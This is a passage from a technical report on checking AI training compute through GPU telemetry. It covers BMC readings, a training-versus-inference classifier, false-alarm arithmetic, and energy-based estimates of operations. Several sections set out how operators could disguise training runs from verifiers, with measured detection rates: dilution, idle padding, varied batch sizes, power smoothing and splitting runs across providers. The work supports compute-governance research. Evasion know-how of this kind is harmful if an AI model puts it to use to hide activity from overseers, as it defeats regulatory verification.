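On most servers, a BMC provides only some of the readings that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses. The table compares the classifier's nine NVML readings with the GPU fields that NVIDIA documents for Redfish. The second column shows how many features are statistics or autocorrelations of each reading, 132 in total. The other 34 features mostly combine readings or describe how they change.

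| NVML reading | Features | H100 | B200 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 18 | Average | Instantaneous | Instantaneous |
| Temperature | 13 | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| GPU utilization | 18 | Not listed | Not listed | Engine activity |
| Memory in use | 18 | Not listed | Not listed | Share of capacity |
| Memory utilization | 13 | Not listed | Not listed | Share of bandwidth |
| GPU and memory clocks | 26 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
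| PCIe traffic, in and out | 26 | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |

An H100's BMC would support 18 of the 132 features and a B200's would support 31. The loss of accuracy can't be calculated from these counts because many of the features overlap. For example, the 13 statistics for the memory clock may add very little if that clock rarely changes. Anyone with the original recordings could measure the loss by removing the readings that the BMC doesn't provide and refitting the classifier, but nobody appears to have published that test.

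A verifier without memory readings would probably confuse training more often with other heavy computing, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. The first of the two forests relies heavily on peak memory use to separate AI from other work, and two of the three kinds of features that detected the hardest disguises also involve memory. The confusion would matter less in a building known to run only AI.

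The effect of losing PCIe traffic data is harder to predict. In the servers that Rahman and Tajdari used for their largest tests, GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink, so PCIe counters would have missed most of that traffic. In a run across many servers, gradients commonly cross PCIe to reach the network, so PCIe traffic could be a better clue there than it was in the experiment.

On a GB200, a classifier could also use tensor-core activity and NVLink traffic, which the in-band one did not have.

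Even with more fields, an out-of-band classifier may not match the accuracy of the in-band one. The nine in-band readings arrive together every second, but the GB200's controller refreshes some signals on different schedules, so a power value and a memory value with the same timestamp can describe different moments. This hardly affects the mean of a 30-second window, but it could weaken a correlation between power and memory when both change quickly. A verifier would need to fit the classifier to recordings from BMCs rather than reuse the in-band version.

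### Tests on BMC readings

No published experiment appears to have separated AI training from inference using BMC readings. Karimi and colleagues came close with Summit's out-of-band power data, but they classified power curves rather than separating training from inference. They also mention a 2022 study by Presser on classifying supercomputer work from out-of-band readings. Presser wanted to detect malicious programs but had no recordings of any to test, according to Karimi and colleagues.

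*NASCENT* describes a machine learning program that estimates how busy a server is from the sensor readings available through its BMC. The program is meant for bare-metal clouds, where the provider cannot install monitoring software on a tenant's server. Its typical error was between 2.9 and 9.3, presumably in percentage points, depending on the workload. It needs only 19 kilobytes of memory, so it could run on the BMC itself.

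That result supports part of the case for BMC monitoring, since it shows that a provider can learn something about a tenant's activity without access to the host. But it is much easier to estimate how busy a server is than to tell what it is doing, because a GPU can be equally busy with training or inference.

Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% result is therefore only indirect evidence for out-of-band classification, because it relies on in-band readings. The case for applying it to out-of-band telemetry is strongest on a GB200, where every reading used has an out-of-band counterpart. The case is weak on an H100, where the BMC may provide only average power, because no experiment using average power alone has covered nearly as wide a range of work.

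### False alarms when training is rare

A classifier that is 98% accurate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a data center has 1,000 GPUs, of which 10 are training, and a verifier checks one window from each. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the classifier would flag

10 × 0.989 ≈ 10 GPUs that are training

990 × 0.0306 ≈ 30 GPUs that are not.

Three out of four flags would be wrong, even though the same classifier had a precision of 97.4% in the experiment. Precision is lower here because only 1% of the GPUs are training, compared with about 62% of the runs in the experiment.

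The classifier's probability score needs the same correction. The software gives training and other work equal total weight during fitting, so a well-calibrated score of 0.9 means the odds of training are 9 to 1 when the two are equally common. If 99 of every 100 GPUs are doing other work, the odds become 9 to 99, and the probability of training is only about 8%.

Repeated checks would remove nearly all the false alarms if the classifier's errors were independent. The verifier could take a second window from each of the 40 flagged GPUs and keep only those that the classifier flagged again. On average, 9.8 of the training GPUs would remain, along with 0.9 of the others. After a third check, the expected number of false alarms would be about 0.03.

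Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a program that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. A false-alarm rate of 3.06% could arise in two extreme ways. In the first, every permitted program occasionally produces a window that resembles training, and repeated checks remove almost all the false alarms. In the second, about 3% of permitted programs resemble training all the time. The same 30 GPUs would then fail every check, and watching them for a week would make the verifier more confident in the wrong result.

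Rahman and Tajdari's overall figures do not show where their classifier falls between these extremes. A count of the permitted runs that had more than half their windows flagged would be more informative than the share of all windows flagged. Without that count, a verifier should at least avoid overlapping windows, because they share readings, and spread the checks over hours or days to cover different conditions.

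Continuous monitoring requires a rule for combining windows. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so 990 permitted GPUs would generate about 87,000 false flags a day at the measured false-positive rate. The rule could be that a GPU counts as training only if the classifier flags most of its windows over an hour. If errors were independent, a permitted GPU would average about four flagged windows out of 120 and a training GPU about 119, so almost any cutoff between them would work.

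The classifier can also make the same error on many GPUs at once. For example, one chatbot service might occupy all 990 of the permitted GPUs. The classifier could then raise almost no false alarms or as many as 990, depending on whether it mistakes that service for training.

A flag is more likely to be correct during the very large runs that compute thresholds target. If 500 of the 1,000 GPUs were training, one window from each GPU would produce about 495 correct flags and 15 false ones. A run that exceeds a legal threshold also occupies its GPUs for weeks, so a verifier could ignore isolated flags and look for large groups of GPUs that the classifier flags persistently. This would not rule out a large permitted service that always resembles training, so the verifier would need other evidence to clear it, such as an inspection of the software.

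## Disguising training, and what it costs the operator

An operator can try to hide training by changing the work itself, rather than falsifying the readings, so that accurate readings resemble those from another activity, such as inference, a scientific program or an idle machine. Two groups tested such disguises in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari altered real training programs and tried to recognize them from in-band telemetry. Kimpson and colleagues altered simulated training runs and looked for them in a whole facility's power draw. Most of the disguises failed, and the ones that worked best against the power meter were expensive. Neither group tested the power smoothing equipment that data centers now install to protect the grid, although it can remove much of the same signal.

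### Five rounds of disguise and detection

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari wrote new disguises aimed at the weaknesses of their current classifier, then retrained it on recordings of those disguises. This produced 20 families of evasion strategies. The table gives detection rates for a version of the classifier trained only on ordinary workloads and for a version also trained on disguises other than the one being tested.

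| Round | What the evader changed | Learned from ordinary work only | Learned from other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How busy the GPU appeared | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Memory use, or resemblance to non-AI programs | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training mixed into inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods, idle time | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread over a server's GPUs | 72–100% | 100% |
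| 5 | Work arranged using knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

Disguised training easily evades a classifier fitted without examples of the disguise. The classifier missed one of the round 2 strategies every time. Once the researchers added recordings of a strategy to the fitting data, the classifier detected that strategy 100% of the time, in every round. A verifier who obtains examples of a disguise can therefore detect it, at least on similar programs and hardware.

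The last column is the better guide to how the classifier would handle a new evasion method. The average was 95.2% across the 18 families that did not use inside knowledge of the classifier. Three of these families fell below 90%: training at low utilization (59%), a feedback controller that adjusted the GPU's activity (80%), and training diluted with inference (87%).

These tests were not completely blind, because the researchers had added several features to the classifier in response to particular disguises and apparently kept those features when they held the same disguises out of the fitting data. The paper also describes the fitting data in two different ways, once as including every other strategy and once as including only strategies from the same and earlier rounds. Many families contain a single variant, and all the disguises are ordinary programs written in PyTorch, a common toolkit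 for training models. Rahman and Tajdari did not test an evader who writes custom GPU code, which would give finer control over what the sensors register.

In round 5, the evader could examine the round 4 classifier and design the training to exploit its weaknesses. The best of these strategies escaped detection 94% of the time. Refitting the classifier on some of them raised detection of the others to between 43% and 87%. Rahman and Tajdari call this a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. It may be more likely than that comparison suggests, because they have released their classifier and invited others to attack it. Any evader could practice against the public version, so a working system would need a private version and regular refitting.

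The family of strategies that scored 43% combined heavy dilution with LoRA, and was the only one the final classifier missed more than half the time. It is also one of the least relevant to a compute threshold, since LoRA adapts a finished model and usually takes far less compute than training one from scratch. This weakness would matter much more for a rule that restricted fine-tuning.

### The price of each disguise

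Rahman and Tajdari argue that diluting training or padding it with idle time would be uneconomic for a frontier developer, but they did not measure the cost. Arithmetic supports their claim about idle time. If the GPUs train only a fifth of the time, the operator needs five times as many GPUs or five times as long to do the same training.

Diluting training with inference is different, because the inference may be useful in itself. A company that already serves a chatbot could mix training into that service and lose much less than one that runs inference only to disguise training. The run would still be slow, since only a small share of each GPU's time goes to training, but a company with a large enough fleet might accept that.

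Some disguises also raise power use outside the GPU. In Rahman and Tajdari's smart-plug measurements, the difference between wall power and reported GPU power was 68–80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. Four of the strategies raised it to 180–230 watts because they kept the processor busy. In-band GPU readings don't show this extra load, but a BMC that reports processor or whole-server power could. In a server whose eight GPUs draw several kilowatts, an extra 100 watts or so would be harder to notice in the total than in the processor's reading.

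### Why many GPUs are harder to disguise than one

Rahman and Tajdari found their four multi-GPU families the easiest to detect. They attribute this to the traffic between GPUs, which differs between training and inference and which an evader also has to disguise. Without an NVLink reading, the classifier could have detected that traffic only indirectly.

The need to synchronize GPUs also means that disguises slow training more. Suppose an operator adds a random pause of up to one second to each training step. A single GPU loses half a second per step on average. If eight GPUs pause for independent random times, all of them have to wait for the longest pause, which averages 0.89 seconds. With a thousand GPUs, the loss is almost the full second. The operator can avoid the extra delay by making every GPU pause together, but simultaneous pauses across many servers are a sign of one synchronized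 job. Slowing down only some of the GPUs doesn't help either. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), which describes a Meta data center, reports that lowering the power limit of one server in a training job also reduced the power draw of the others, because they had to wait for it.

A large run also gives the verifier more evidence. If a disguise lowered the detection rate to 43% on each of 1,000 GPUs, the classifier would still flag about 430 of them at any moment. At the measured false-alarm rate, 1,000 GPUs doing permitted work would produce about 31 flags. The disguise would have to hide nearly every GPU to bring the count down to that level. This assumes that the classifier's misses are scattered. If it constantly missed the same GPUs, the other 430 would still stand out, but a disguise that always evaded detection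 on one GPU would probably do so on all of them.

The experimental evidence for this advantage is weaker than the 100% result makes it seem. The four families contain only six variants, all run on single servers with at most eight GPUs. In round 5, the researchers added more recordings of large language models running inference on data center GPUs, which suggests the earlier data had too few. If most of the multi-GPU recordings were of training, a classifier could score well by labeling any group of busy GPUs as training.

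### Hiding the cadence from a power meter

Kimpson and colleagues consider an evader who tries to hide the rhythm of the training steps from their Viterbi tracker. The tracker needs at least two readings a second, so the results below apply to a facility meter or to unusually fast BMC readings, not to a BMC polled once a second.

The researchers simulated eight strategies for disguising training, at 46 settings in all. The tracker detected at least 95% of the five-minute recordings at 43 of those settings. Simpler tests that look for a fixed frequency did much worse. Seven of the eight strategies could hide a large share of recordings from them, up to 88% in two cases. The table shows the evader's best result against the tracker and includes one extra form of work variation that the researchers tested separately.

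| What the evader changed | Most recordings hidden | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular idle time between steps | 24% | 159% more time |
| Cadence that drifts on purpose | 3% | Up to several times the normal duration |
| Amount of work in each step, first form | 55% | No extra time, but 267% more compute |
| Amount of work in each step, second form | 73% | 93% more compute |
| Slipping step boundaries, a different cadence, gentler transitions, filled pauses or dilution | 0% | Mostly not measured |

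Adding still more idle time made the first strategy worse. It cost 375% more time and hid only 12% of recordings.

Kimpson and colleagues also cite measurements by Gargiulo and Kulp, who found that four strategies against a probe on a single GPU reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. All four slow training because they insert or substitute work.

Varying the work per step avoids that cost. The program processes more data before some weight updates and less before others, so the steps have no regular length, but the GPUs are always doing real training. The price is that the model learns less from the same data. In the standard approximation that Kimpson and colleagues use, an update based on a batch of B examples makes the following fraction of the progress of an ideal update:

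h(B) = B / (B + N)

N is the noise scale, which depends on the model and data. A batch of size N makes half the ideal progress and a batch of 2N makes two-thirds, so doubling the data yields only a third more progress. Very large batches therefore waste data, and a schedule that makes some steps very long uses a lot of data in a few inefficient updates.

The researchers measured how much extra compute the disguise requires by training a 30-million-parameter language model on 400 million tokens with and without it. The first form needed 267% more compute than undisguised training to reach the same quality, whereas the formula had predicted 163%. The second form, which keeps the usual number of updates, needed 93% more, or 81% after the researchers tuned the training settings for it.

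These figures are hard to estimate for a frontier model. By the formula, the penalty for the first form could be anywhere from 53% to 184%, depending on the noise scale. It is smallest when the noise scale is much larger than the normal batch, because even the long steps are then fairly efficient. A developer whose normal batches are small for its model would therefore face a smaller penalty than one whose batches are already near the efficient limit.

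This kind of penalty also increases the number of operations counted under a threshold rule. At a 93% penalty, a run that would normally take 6 × 10^24 operations would take about 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the EU threshold.

### A day of observation

A training run lasts far longer than one five-minute recording, so an evader who hides most recordings may still be caught. Kimpson and colleagues simulated 200 day-long runs for each form of work variation. They combined the scores of successive recordings in a test that lets the verifier stop at any time and keeps the chance of ever accusing an innocent facility at about 0.1%. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the test raised three false alarms.

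| Time observed | Runs detected, first form | Runs detected, second form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

This test would never detect most of the 13% of runs that remained hidden after a day, however long the verifier watched. Their tracker scores looked like those of a permitted facility, so the evidence did not accumulate. Whether a run ended up in this group depended largely on its cadence, which an operator can influence.

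A better detector would undo some of the concealment. The tracker scores only the best frequency path through a recording. When the researchers added up the evidence from all possible paths instead, detection of single recordings rose from 45% to 61% for the first form and from 28% to 36% for the second, but most of the concealment remained.

The dilution result does not show that the tracker would find a run hidden in a large amount of ordinary inference. In that simulation, as the main run's share of the facility's power fell, smaller training and fine-tuning jobs took up the difference, and these jobs have cadences that the tracker could also detect. In a separate test, however, Kimpson and colleagues' other detection methods recognized every run that made up half of the load.

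These tests did not cover asynchronous training or training with steps too long for the tracker's search range. Lengthening the steps usually means enlarging the batch, which eventually brings the same learning penalty as work variation.

### Energy per token and power per second

Rahman and Tajdari expect detection to win in the long run because the backward pass roughly triples the energy used per token. They conclude that an evader can shift the energy use or train less, but cannot make training use as little energy as inference on the same data.

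That holds for energy per token, but a sensor reads power:

power = energy per token × tokens per second

An operator can change a GPU's power draw by choosing how many tokens it processes per second. If training takes 3 joules per token, a GPU that processes 200 tokens a second draws 600 watts. At 100 tokens a second, it draws 300 watts, ignoring the power the chip uses when idle, and the run takes twice as long but uses the same energy. At either speed, some inference workload would draw the same power. Measured power differences between training and inference don't reliably distinguish the two, since the results from Patel and colleagues and from Vercellino and colleagues point in opposite directions.

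Energy use can disprove some of an operator's claims, such as that a group of GPUs was idle for a month when they used enough energy to train a model. Throttling the GPUs or adding idle time lowers a run's average power, but does not cut its total energy by the same proportion. A verifier with a trustworthy count of the tokens an inference service processed could also check whether the GPUs used more energy than the service needed. For example, if the service should have used 1 joule per token for a billion tokens but the GPUs used 2 billion joules, the unexplained billion joules would be enough to train on about 330 million tokens, at about 3 joules per token.

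A BMC does not count tokens, so the count would have to come from the operator, who could inflate it. The threefold ratio also varies. It compares training with a forward pass over the same text, processed in bulk. Decode is less efficient than bulk processing, so generating a token can take more energy than the ratio implies, sometimes perhaps more than training on one. LoRA freezes most of the weights, so the program can skip the part of the backward pass that calculates changes to them, which brings the ratio closer to two.

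Energy per operation also varies with the operator's settings. According to Ardestani and colleagues, Meta expected about 10% more total throughput from the same power supply by limiting each GB200 to 960 watts instead of 1,200 and installing more of them. A verifier therefore can't use energy to calculate exactly how much training happened, only to set an approximate upper limit. Compute accounting addresses how much training an operator could hide beneath that limit.

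### Flattening power to protect the grid

The power swings that make a training run recognizable are also a serious nuisance to electricity suppliers. Choukse and colleagues describe three limits that a utility may impose on a data center: how fast its power may rise or fall, how far it may fluctuate over short periods, and how much of the fluctuation may lie at frequencies that could damage generators or destabilize transmission lines. The second and third apply directly to the regular power swings of a training run. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) cites reliability guidance that points toward making similar limits on oscillating demand a condition of connecting to the grid. An honest operator may therefore have to smooth its power draw to be allowed to train.

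An operator can hide training's power pulses by running filler calculations whenever the real work pauses. Meta uses this method to smooth power draw at a 150-megawatt site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its smoother runs continuously, can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU by itself, and backs off when it detects that it is delaying the training program. Ardestani and colleagues report that it slowed applications by less than 3% and completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster. An engineer can turn it on with a single software setting.

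Oracle has adopted a similar method for large training jobs on its cloud, according to Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. Standard power and utilization readings were too slow to control it, so the software repeatedly sends the GPU a tiny task and measures how long it takes to finish. If the task finishes quickly, the GPU is free for filler work. Microsoft's version, Firefly, slowed training by less than 5%, but it used many processor cores to monitor the GPUs every millisecond.

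NVIDIA built a second method into the GB200. An administrator sets a power floor, and the chip burns extra energy whenever the workload would draw less. The chip can also limit how quickly power rises and falls. Cloud providers can program these settings out-of-band, without the customer's cooperation. In a simulation based on the production training run that Choukse and colleagues recorded, a floor at 90% of the GPU's rated power, the highest the GB200 allows, increased energy use by 10.5%. Some fluctuation remains above that floor.

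The circuit wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with the five years a GPU typically lasts. Oracle estimates that it lasts one to two years and calls the feature impractical in the long term.

**Energy storage.** Batteries or capacitors can charge while the GPUs are waiting and discharge while the GPUs are computing. *EasyRider* describes a rack-level system, tested on a 10-kilowatt prototype, that does this without changing the training software or wasting energy on filler. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes a product that uses the same idea. Its power supplies store 65 joules per GPU and cut a rack's peak draw from the grid by 30% while the rack trained a language model.

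A GPU that draws 700 watts for 0.7 seconds and 490 watts for 0.3 seconds averages 637 watts. To keep the supply constant, the storage has to absorb 147 watts for 0.3 seconds, or 44 joules, which is within its 65-joule capacity. If the same pattern took ten seconds instead of one, the storage would have to absorb 441 joules. Capacitors of this size can therefore flatten power swings that repeat at an ordinary rate, but would leave much of the variation in slower ones.

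**Staggered starts.** A scheduler can also delay some jobs slightly so that their power peaks do not coincide. Zhu, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing*, calculated that an average delay of about two seconds would reduce the mean-square power fluctuation between 0.2 and 2 Hz by 74%, roughly halving the typical swing. This works only for separate jobs, since the power draw of GPUs in one synchronized run still rises and falls together. *From Grid to Chip* (2026), a review of data center power systems, describes workload-based smoothing as only a supplement to other measures.

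Operators often combine these methods. Oracle says its measures include capacitors, energy storage, gradual power changes in the GPU and software control. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining energy storage in the rack with power smoothing in the GPU.

### Where the signal survives

Each method acts at a different point between the chip and the grid, so its effect on a reading depends on where the sensor is.

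| Method | GPU's own power reading | Facility meter | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler work | Flatter | Flatter | Energy and a slight slowdown |
| Power floor in the GPU | Flatter, within limits | Flatter, within limits | Energy and wear |
| Rack storage | Unchanged | Flatter | Equipment |
| Staggered starts | Unchanged | Flatter with several jobs | A short delay |

When storage smooths the power draw, BMC readings have an advantage over a facility meter because the GPU's sensor is on the chip's side of the storage and still registers every swing. Kimpson and colleagues, who did not simulate storage, suggest that a verifier could place a second meter between the storage and the GPUs. They say a meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the training run.

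Filler work and power floors are worse for BMC monitoring because they change the GPU's own power draw. They can also hide the slower power changes that one-second readings would otherwise capture. NVIDIA says its power burner holds the GPU's draw constant when work stops, while waiting for the work to resume. This could hide both checkpoint pauses and the sharp drop in power when a job fails.

Other readings might separate real work from filler. While the hardware holds up the power during a checkpoint, traffic between GPUs should fall, and tensor-core activity may fall too. Filler work is harder to recognize. Meta's version deliberately uses the tensor cores, and Oracle notes that it is hard to tell from standard telemetry whether a busy GPU is training or smoothing its power draw. But Meta's filler does not use the GPU's main memory, so memory traffic could still drop during the pauses.

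Nobody appears to have tested a training classifier on smoothed runs. Rahman and Tajdari's feedback controller may be the closest tested equivalent. It completely defeated the classifier fitted only to ordinary work, but the refitted classifier detected it about 80% of the time, even with no examples of it in the fitting data. A verifier would want to include recordings of each common smoothing system in that data.

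### Why a flat trace is not evidence of concealment

A flat power trace would be strong evidence of hidden training only if operators who were hiding training were much more likely to produce one than other operators, which is no longer a safe assumption. The companies with the largest declared training runs have the strongest reasons to smooth their power draw, and a busy inference cluster can also draw nearly constant power. A verifier who treated flat traces as suspicious would mostly accuse operators who were complying with the grid's rules.

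A flat power trace is not evidence that training is absent. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that hiding from a power meter is expensive, but an operator that has already paid to smooth its power draw, in order to satisfy a utility, gets whatever concealment the smoothing provides at no extra cost.

The verifier could ask operators to declare what smoothing they use and then check the declaration. The nvidia-smi manual hosted by Arch Linux lists fields that show whether power smoothing is on, the current floor in watts and how much life the smoothing circuit has left. The remaining life would roughly indicate how heavily an operator had used the feature. nvidia-smi reads these fields in-band, but NVIDIA says administrators can change the smoothing settings through Redfish, so a BMC may be able to report at least the settings. Such a record would show that the operator smoothed the power and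 how, but not the reason for doing so.

### Splitting a run across sites or providers

An operator can also divide a run so that no single observer measures all of it. As with smoothing, operators can have ordinary reasons to do this. Choukse and colleagues mention training jobs that span several data centers on the same grid, and Oracle's *OCI redefines top-level AI performance with Zettascale10 and Acceleron* describes a single cluster spread across many data centers linked by optical fiber. A rule applied to each building separately would undercount these runs even if nobody was trying to evade it.

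Deliberately splitting a training run among cloud providers is the "structuring" problem that Heim and colleagues described. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 paper by Seferis and Fist, who argue that regulators can detect such splitting as long as each provider reliably recognizes training on its own GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari offer their classifier as a way to meet that condition, but they did not test it on a split run.

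The condition is demanding because the regulator has to find most of the parts. Suppose a tenant divides a run of 1.5 × 10^25 operations equally among ten providers. The regulator has to identify at least seven parts for the known total to exceed 10^25. If each provider independently has an 87% chance of recognizing its part, the regulator will find seven or more about 97% of the time. At 43%, the chance falls to about 8%. The tenant would probably use the same disguise everywhere, so the providers would tend to succeed or fail together, which would make the real odds lower than 97% in the first case and higher than 8% in the second.

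Even if every provider recognized its part, someone would still have to establish that the parts belonged to the same run. Customer records could help, unless the tenant rented through several companies. Telemetry could also link the parts, because the sites have to exchange model updates from time to time. If the GPUs wait during an exchange, their power should fall at about the same moment at every site. BMC readings are precise enough to compare pauses of several seconds, provided that the providers' clocks agree and the providers share their records. A tenant could weaken this link by exchanging updates less often or by continuing to train during exchanges, but either change could slow the model's learning.

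## Estimating total compute from energy and utilization

A classifier can identify which GPUs are training, but a compute threshold depends on how many operations they performed. No BMC reports that number, so a verifier has to estimate it from how busy the GPUs were or how much energy they used.

### GPU-hours and the fraction of peak speed

The simplest estimate multiplies four quantities:

operations = number of GPUs × time × peak speed × fraction of peak achieved

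Suppose an operator runs 1,024 A100s for 30 days. Each A100 can perform at most 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so together they could perform at most 8.3 × 10^23 operations. If they average 40% of peak, the total is 3.3 × 10^23.

The first three quantities are easy to obtain from an inventory, a record of when the GPUs were on and a data sheet. The fraction of peak is harder to estimate because it varies so much. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by engineers at NVIDIA, reports that training on a group of the company's clusters averaged about 20% of peak over two weeks, below the 35–50% they consider healthy. For the 1,024 A100s, any fraction from 20% to 50% is plausible, which gives a total of 1.7 to 4.1 × 10^23 operations.

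GPU utilization can't be used as the fraction of peak throughput, because it doesn't measure how much arithmetic a program does. In the Llama 2 run that Latif and colleagues measured, GPU utilization averaged 93%. Using 93% as the fraction of peak for the 1,024 A100s would give 7.7 × 10^23 operations, more than four times the total for GPUs that achieved 20% of peak.

A case from NVIDIA shows that a busy GPU can do little useful arithmetic. Training a robotics model on 256 H100s was slower than expected because someone had left a debugging option on. The option added CPU checks to every exchange of data between GPUs, so the tensor cores sat idle for most of each step. Turning it off raised the fraction of peak throughput 2.5-fold, though GPU utilization could have been high both before and after.

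### Tensor-core activity as a better measure

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* estimates the missing fraction from two hardware readings:

fraction of peak ≈ tensor-core activity × (clock speed / maximum clock speed)

Tensor-core activity is the share of clock cycles in which the matrix circuits are working. Each active cycle delivers the same number of operations at any clock speed, so operations per second fall in proportion to the clock speed. For example, an H100 whose tensor cores are active in half of all cycles, at 90% of their maximum clock speed, is running at about 45% of its peak operations per second.

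The formula omits arithmetic outside the tensor cores. This causes little error for transformers, the design behind most language models, because matrix multiplications make up 99.8% of the operations in a typical transformer layer.

The engineers first tested the formula on matrix multiplications, where they knew the exact number of operations. They ran 500 multiplications of random sizes for each of seven combinations of GPU and number format. The average error for each combination was between 0.6 and 3.5 percentage points. The estimate was usually a little too high because the software pads matrices to fit fixed block sizes, and the GPU multiplies the padding too.

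They then compared the estimate with the figures that training software reported for 608 real jobs on 8 to 5,888 H100s. The two averages were nearly the same, at 25.0% and 25.1% of peak. For individual jobs, the estimate differed from the reported figure by an average of 6.2 percentage points, about a quarter of the average utilization. The estimate was closer for large jobs, which are the ones a threshold targets. The average difference was below 5 points for every job size from 768 GPUs up.

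Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software's figures. For one 288-GPU job, the software reported 54% of peak, while the hardware readings gave 26%. Its formula used sizes that were too large for parts of the model and overcounted the operations roughly threefold. The corrected formula gave 18%. A mismatch between a developer's declared compute and the hardware readings therefore does not prove deception.

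The same level of tensor-core activity can represent different rates of computation, depending on the number format. An H100's peak is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,978 trillion for 8-bit ones, so 50% activity could mean 495 or 989 trillion. A verifier who doesn't know the format can be wrong by a factor of two, or more if the operator also uses other formats.

A single run can mix formats. NVIDIA trained one model on 6,144 GB200s using 16-, 8- and 4-bit numbers, and calculated an effective peak for the mixture:

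P = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / (F₁/P₁ + F₂/P₂ + …)

F₁ is the number of operations in the first format, P₁ is the GPU's peak speed in that format, and so on. If half of the operations are 16-bit, at a peak of 2,500 trillion per second, and half are 8-bit, at 5,000 trillion, the effective peak is about 3,333 trillion. With this correction, the hardware estimate and the software's figure differed by less than one percentage point on average. However, the verifier would need to know the mixture, which in this case came from the developer.

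Hardware counters could provide part of that information. Wassermann and colleagues list separate in-band counters for integer, half-precision and double-precision work on the tensor cores, plus one for tensor work of any kind. NVIDIA's *GPM Enums* defines the last as the percentage of time the SMs were doing any tensor operations. Their list has no separate counter for 8-bit floating-point work.

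**Clock speed.** The definition refers to time, but the counters seem to measure shares of clock cycles, and a GPU that slows its clock when idle has fewer idle cycles to count. If a GPU computes at full speed for 30 seconds at 2,000 MHz and then idles for 30 seconds at 345 MHz, it is active for half of the time but 85% of the cycles. Multiplying by the true average clock speed corrects the error, but using a single sample from the busy half does not. Wassermann and colleagues found that raw SM activity differed from a detailed profiler's value by 28 percentage points on average, and by 2.3 points after they corrected for clock speed. They saw signs of the same problem in tensor-core activity.

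All of these tests used readings from software on the host. The GB200's BMC reports tensor-core activity and clock speed, so the method should work out-of-band there, although nobody appears to have published a test. An H100's BMC may provide only power, in which case the verifier would have to estimate compute from energy.

### What one operation costs in energy

If every operation used the same energy, a verifier could calculate the number of operations by dividing the total energy by the energy per operation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines how well this works when the operator is trying to cheat. The same researchers designed the cadence tracker, but this paper considers only how much computing took place, not what kind.

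Their model divides a GPU's power P into two parts:

P = r × F + P₀

F is the number of operations per second and r is the energy each one uses. P₀ is the overhead, the power that the GPU draws whether or not it is computing. The energy per operation is

r = α × (C / N) × V²

where C is the electrical capacitance of the chip's circuits, α is the share of it that switches in each clock cycle, N is the number of operations completed per cycle, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed is absent because a faster clock raises power and operations equally. It still has an indirect effect, since a higher clock speed usually requires a higher voltage.

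To measure how much r varies, Kimpson and colleagues ran matrix multiplications on an A100 with five number formats, six kinds of data and two patterns of memory use.

| What changed | Ratio of highest to lowest energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| Data values | 1.88 |
| Data held on the chip or fetched from main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated, not measured) |

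Number format affects energy per operation the most because longer numbers use more circuitry. Data values also matter because a circuit uses energy when its bits change. Multiplying zeros changes very few bits, while alternating between opposite bit patterns changes nearly all of them. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) found that an A100's power draw varied by up to 67% when only the values in the matrices changed.

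Memory traffic had little effect because a large matrix multiplication uses each number many times after fetching it. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger effect in programs that spend most of their time fetching data, such as decode.

Each 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). At those rates, 10^26 operations would take about 31 to 61 gigawatt-hours at the GPUs, not counting the rest of the data center. The low end comes from multiplying zeros. Random numbers chosen to imitate real model data used about as much energy as the most energy-intensive pattern, so the high end is more realistic.

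Even the high end is probably too low for a real training run. The measured GPUs computed without interruption, whereas GPUs in a training run also draw power while they wait for data and for each other. An A100 that draws 370 watts and achieves 40% of its peak uses about 3.0 picojoules per operation, or 82 gigawatt-hours for 10^26 operations.

With the same figures, the energy total alone gives only a loose estimate of compute. At 370 watts each, the 1,024 A100s would use about 273 megawatt-hours in 30 days. Dividing by 3.0 picojoules per operation gives the correct 3.3 × 10^23 operations, and dividing by 2.19 gives 4.5 × 10^23. Dividing by 1.10 gives 8.9 × 10^23, which is more than the GPUs could perform at peak speed, so at that rate the energy reading adds no information beyond a count of GPU-hours.

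A verifier would also need separate figures for each GPU model. An H100 running at its peak of 989 trillion operations per second while drawing 700 watts would use 0.71 picojoules per operation. A GB200 GPU running at 2,500 trillion operations per second and drawing 1,200 watts would use 0.48 picojoules. Applying the A100's figures to either chip could seriously undercount the operations it performed.

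### Measuring energy over weeks

Total energy is fairly easy to measure on servers whose BMC reports a cumulative counter. Because the GPU keeps the running total, one reading at the start of the month and one at the end would in principle be enough.

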